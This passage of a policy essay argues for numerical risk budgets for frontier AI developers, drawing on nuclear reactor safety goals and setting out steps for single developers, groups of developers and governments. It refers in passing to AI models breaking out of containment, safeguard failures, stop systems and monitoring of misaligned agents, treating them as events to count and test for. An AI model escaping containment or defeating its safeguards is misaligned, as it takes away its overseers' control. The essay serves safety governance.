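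She also gives one of the strongest reasons to distrust a budget. AI might begin to improve itself rapidly, so it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, considers risk thresholds hard to implement. Its members would benefit from that conclusion because they would have to meet any threshold, but expert estimates vary widely, which supports it.

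The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, criticises existing frameworks for implying unreasonable confidence that developers can manage the danger. A budget could add to that confidence if readers mistook "2.7 in a million" for a measurement. But it could also make the confidence easier to challenge, because critics can question the evidence for a factor of 1 in 800 more easily than they can question a phrase like "strong argument".

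Koessler and colleagues propose, as a compromise, that developers use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. Release decisions then depend less directly on risk estimates, which are the least reliable numbers. But capability thresholds can also be hard to apply, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's early warning threshold show. The compromise also sets no limit on how many models may operate just below the threshold. A developer could follow it for each model and also keep a rough total of the risk from all of them.

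Competition is a harder objection because better statistics would not remove it. An honest developer with a high risk estimate could lose customers to a careless one, and would lose more if it withheld its model. Anthropic's retreat from its earlier commitment shows that this concern already affects policy, even at a company that outside assessments rank first.

No regulator can yet check AI developers' risk estimates the way nuclear regulators can check those for reactors. The AI Act gives the European Commission power to evaluate an AI model and to restrict or withdraw it. Those powers could support a risk budget, but the Commission would need people who can rebuild a developer's risk model and see the evidence behind it.

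These objections rule out letting a developer release a model simply because its own estimate fell below a limit, but they are much weaker against publishing the estimate. A company that calls its risk "low" has already made an uncertain judgement, and a range such as 0.1 to 100 in a million would express that judgement with less false precision than a single figure.

### The institutions behind reactor targets

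| | Power reactors | Frontier AI at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating data | Thousands of reactor-years, with required event reports | Months of use for each model, with uneven incident reports |
| Shared standards | Published standards for risk assessment | Separate company frameworks |
| Peer review | Outside experts apply a common standard | Reviewers use their own methods and may face redactions |
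| Licensing body | Operators need a licence | Developers need no licence in the United States or the EU |
| Design change | Plants run for decades | Developers update or replace models within months |

Existing AI standards do not fill the gap. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most predate frontier models and were written for narrow AI systems.

Nuclear regulators set safety goals before all the items in the table were in place. The NRC adopted its goals in 1986, and four years later it still considered risk estimates too uncertain for licensing. So goals can be useful before reliable estimates exist. But a trial period for AI would lack the detailed engineering rules that protected the public while the reactor estimates improved.

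Japan's reactor operators have decades of data, but without a regulator's approval of their risk assessments, outsiders cannot tell how far to trust the low estimates. AI developers with similar data but no independent review could have the same problem.

Developers and governments can create the first four institutions over time. But few developers would accept slow design change, which would also delay useful models. A partial substitute is to assess what several models share, such as an isolation system or filters. Anthropic's policy allows one analysis to cover a broad category of models. An update would then need a full new estimate only if it took the model outside that category, for example by giving it a dangerous ability that the analysis had assumed it lacked.

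### What a developer could do alone

A developer could start by assigning numerical probabilities to the words it uses to describe risk. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does this with a published scale, on which "exceptionally unlikely" means a probability of no more than 1 per cent. A scale for AI would have to go much lower, because 1 per cent a year is 100 times the hypothetical ceiling for all frontier AI. Anthropic already has a suitable three-factor structure and could give a numerical range for each factor.

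A company could also set its own provisional limit and publish it as a reference value, like those French regulators use. If a model's estimated risk exceeded the limit, the company would have to explain why publicly and make a plan to reduce the risk. It would also keep its existing rules, so a low risk estimate alone would not allow it to deploy a model that had crossed a capability threshold.

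A developer can count intermediate events without an agreement with competitors. It can record each confirmed breakout or safeguard failure, how long its models had been running, and which barriers still worked. OpenAI could test its stop system at random times and publish how often the system failed. These tests would require few resources compared with monitoring that takes a fifth more computing.

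Outside review could also improve. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with power over its board, request external reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. thezvi notes that the trust had not requested a review of the August report. It could request one for the next report and ask the reviewers to give their own numerical range for the risk before they see Anthropic's.

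A developer acting alone cannot fix the competitive problem, but none of these steps requires it to stop while others continue. The main drawback is embarrassment if its figures make it look worse than a competitor that publishes none.

### What needs several developers

Developers would have to agree on what counts as a breakout before anyone could compare their rates. They would also gain from pooling their records. Suppose the target is one breakout in 1,000 model-years. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that it meets this target, a developer needs about 3,000 model-years without a breakout. One of the invented developers, with three deployed models, would take 1,000 years to accumulate that record, and all four together would take 250. For a less serious event with a target of once in ten model-years, the wait falls from ten years for one developer to two and a half years for all four.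 Pooling therefore helps most with minor failures, so the developers should pool those records first. The records would have to come from similar models with similar safeguards, or the pooled rate would mean little.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already taken part in a joint assessment, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk from misaligned AI agents inside the four companies. In the next such study, every company could provide estimates in the same form and undergo the same tests.

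Cotra writes that social and legal obstacles make it hard for competitors to share detailed information, and that researchers learn about other companies' work mainly from what those companies publish. An outside body could collect developers' confidential records and publish the combined rates.

Several developers could also adopt limits that take effect only if the others adopt them. Anthropic's policy already includes commitments that depend on what competitors do. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a wider plan that OpenAI published on 30 November. Developers would agree on successive limits to AI abilities and have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. The proposal leaves open where the first limit lies and what evidence developers would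 need to pass the check. A shared risk estimate could be part of that evidence, though a test of monitoring would probably be easier to agree on first.

A voluntary group of developers should not set the total risk that the public must bear. It could divide a risk limit among its members, but any company outside the group could offset their restraint by adding risk of its own.

### What needs a state

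Only a government can require every developer in its jurisdiction to report, can inspect evidence that developers want to withhold, and can stop a release against a company's wishes. The government should also set the risk ceiling.

Anthropic and OpenAI both accept a larger role for outside authority. Anthropic's policy says that third parties should probably decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether it is adequate. OpenAI wants mandatory national safety rules based on capability, and has backed California bills on independent assessments and standards for AI auditors. Neither position commits the company to a numerical limit, but such a limit could not work until inspectors and auditors were in place.

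A government could begin by requiring developers to submit risk estimates in a standard form, without setting a maximum. Inspectors would recalculate a sample of them using other developers' assumptions. If two teams repeatedly got results that differed a hundredfold for the same model, the government could not yet use the figures to divide up an overall risk limit. In the meantime, it could enforce simpler rules, such as the ban on deployments in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, and require developers to report every serious breakout.

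The regulator could refuse models whose estimated risk was far above a budget once the estimates were consistent enough to separate clear failures from uncertain cases. It would take longer before the regulator could approve models for falling below a budget, because a missing cause or a flawed argument affects a low estimate much more. Tradable shares could be introduced only after that.

National rules would also leave gaps. The three companies that failed the Future of Life Institute's assessment are based in the United States, China and France. A regulator can control what foreign companies sell in its own market, but it cannot inspect a training run abroad without the other country's cooperation.
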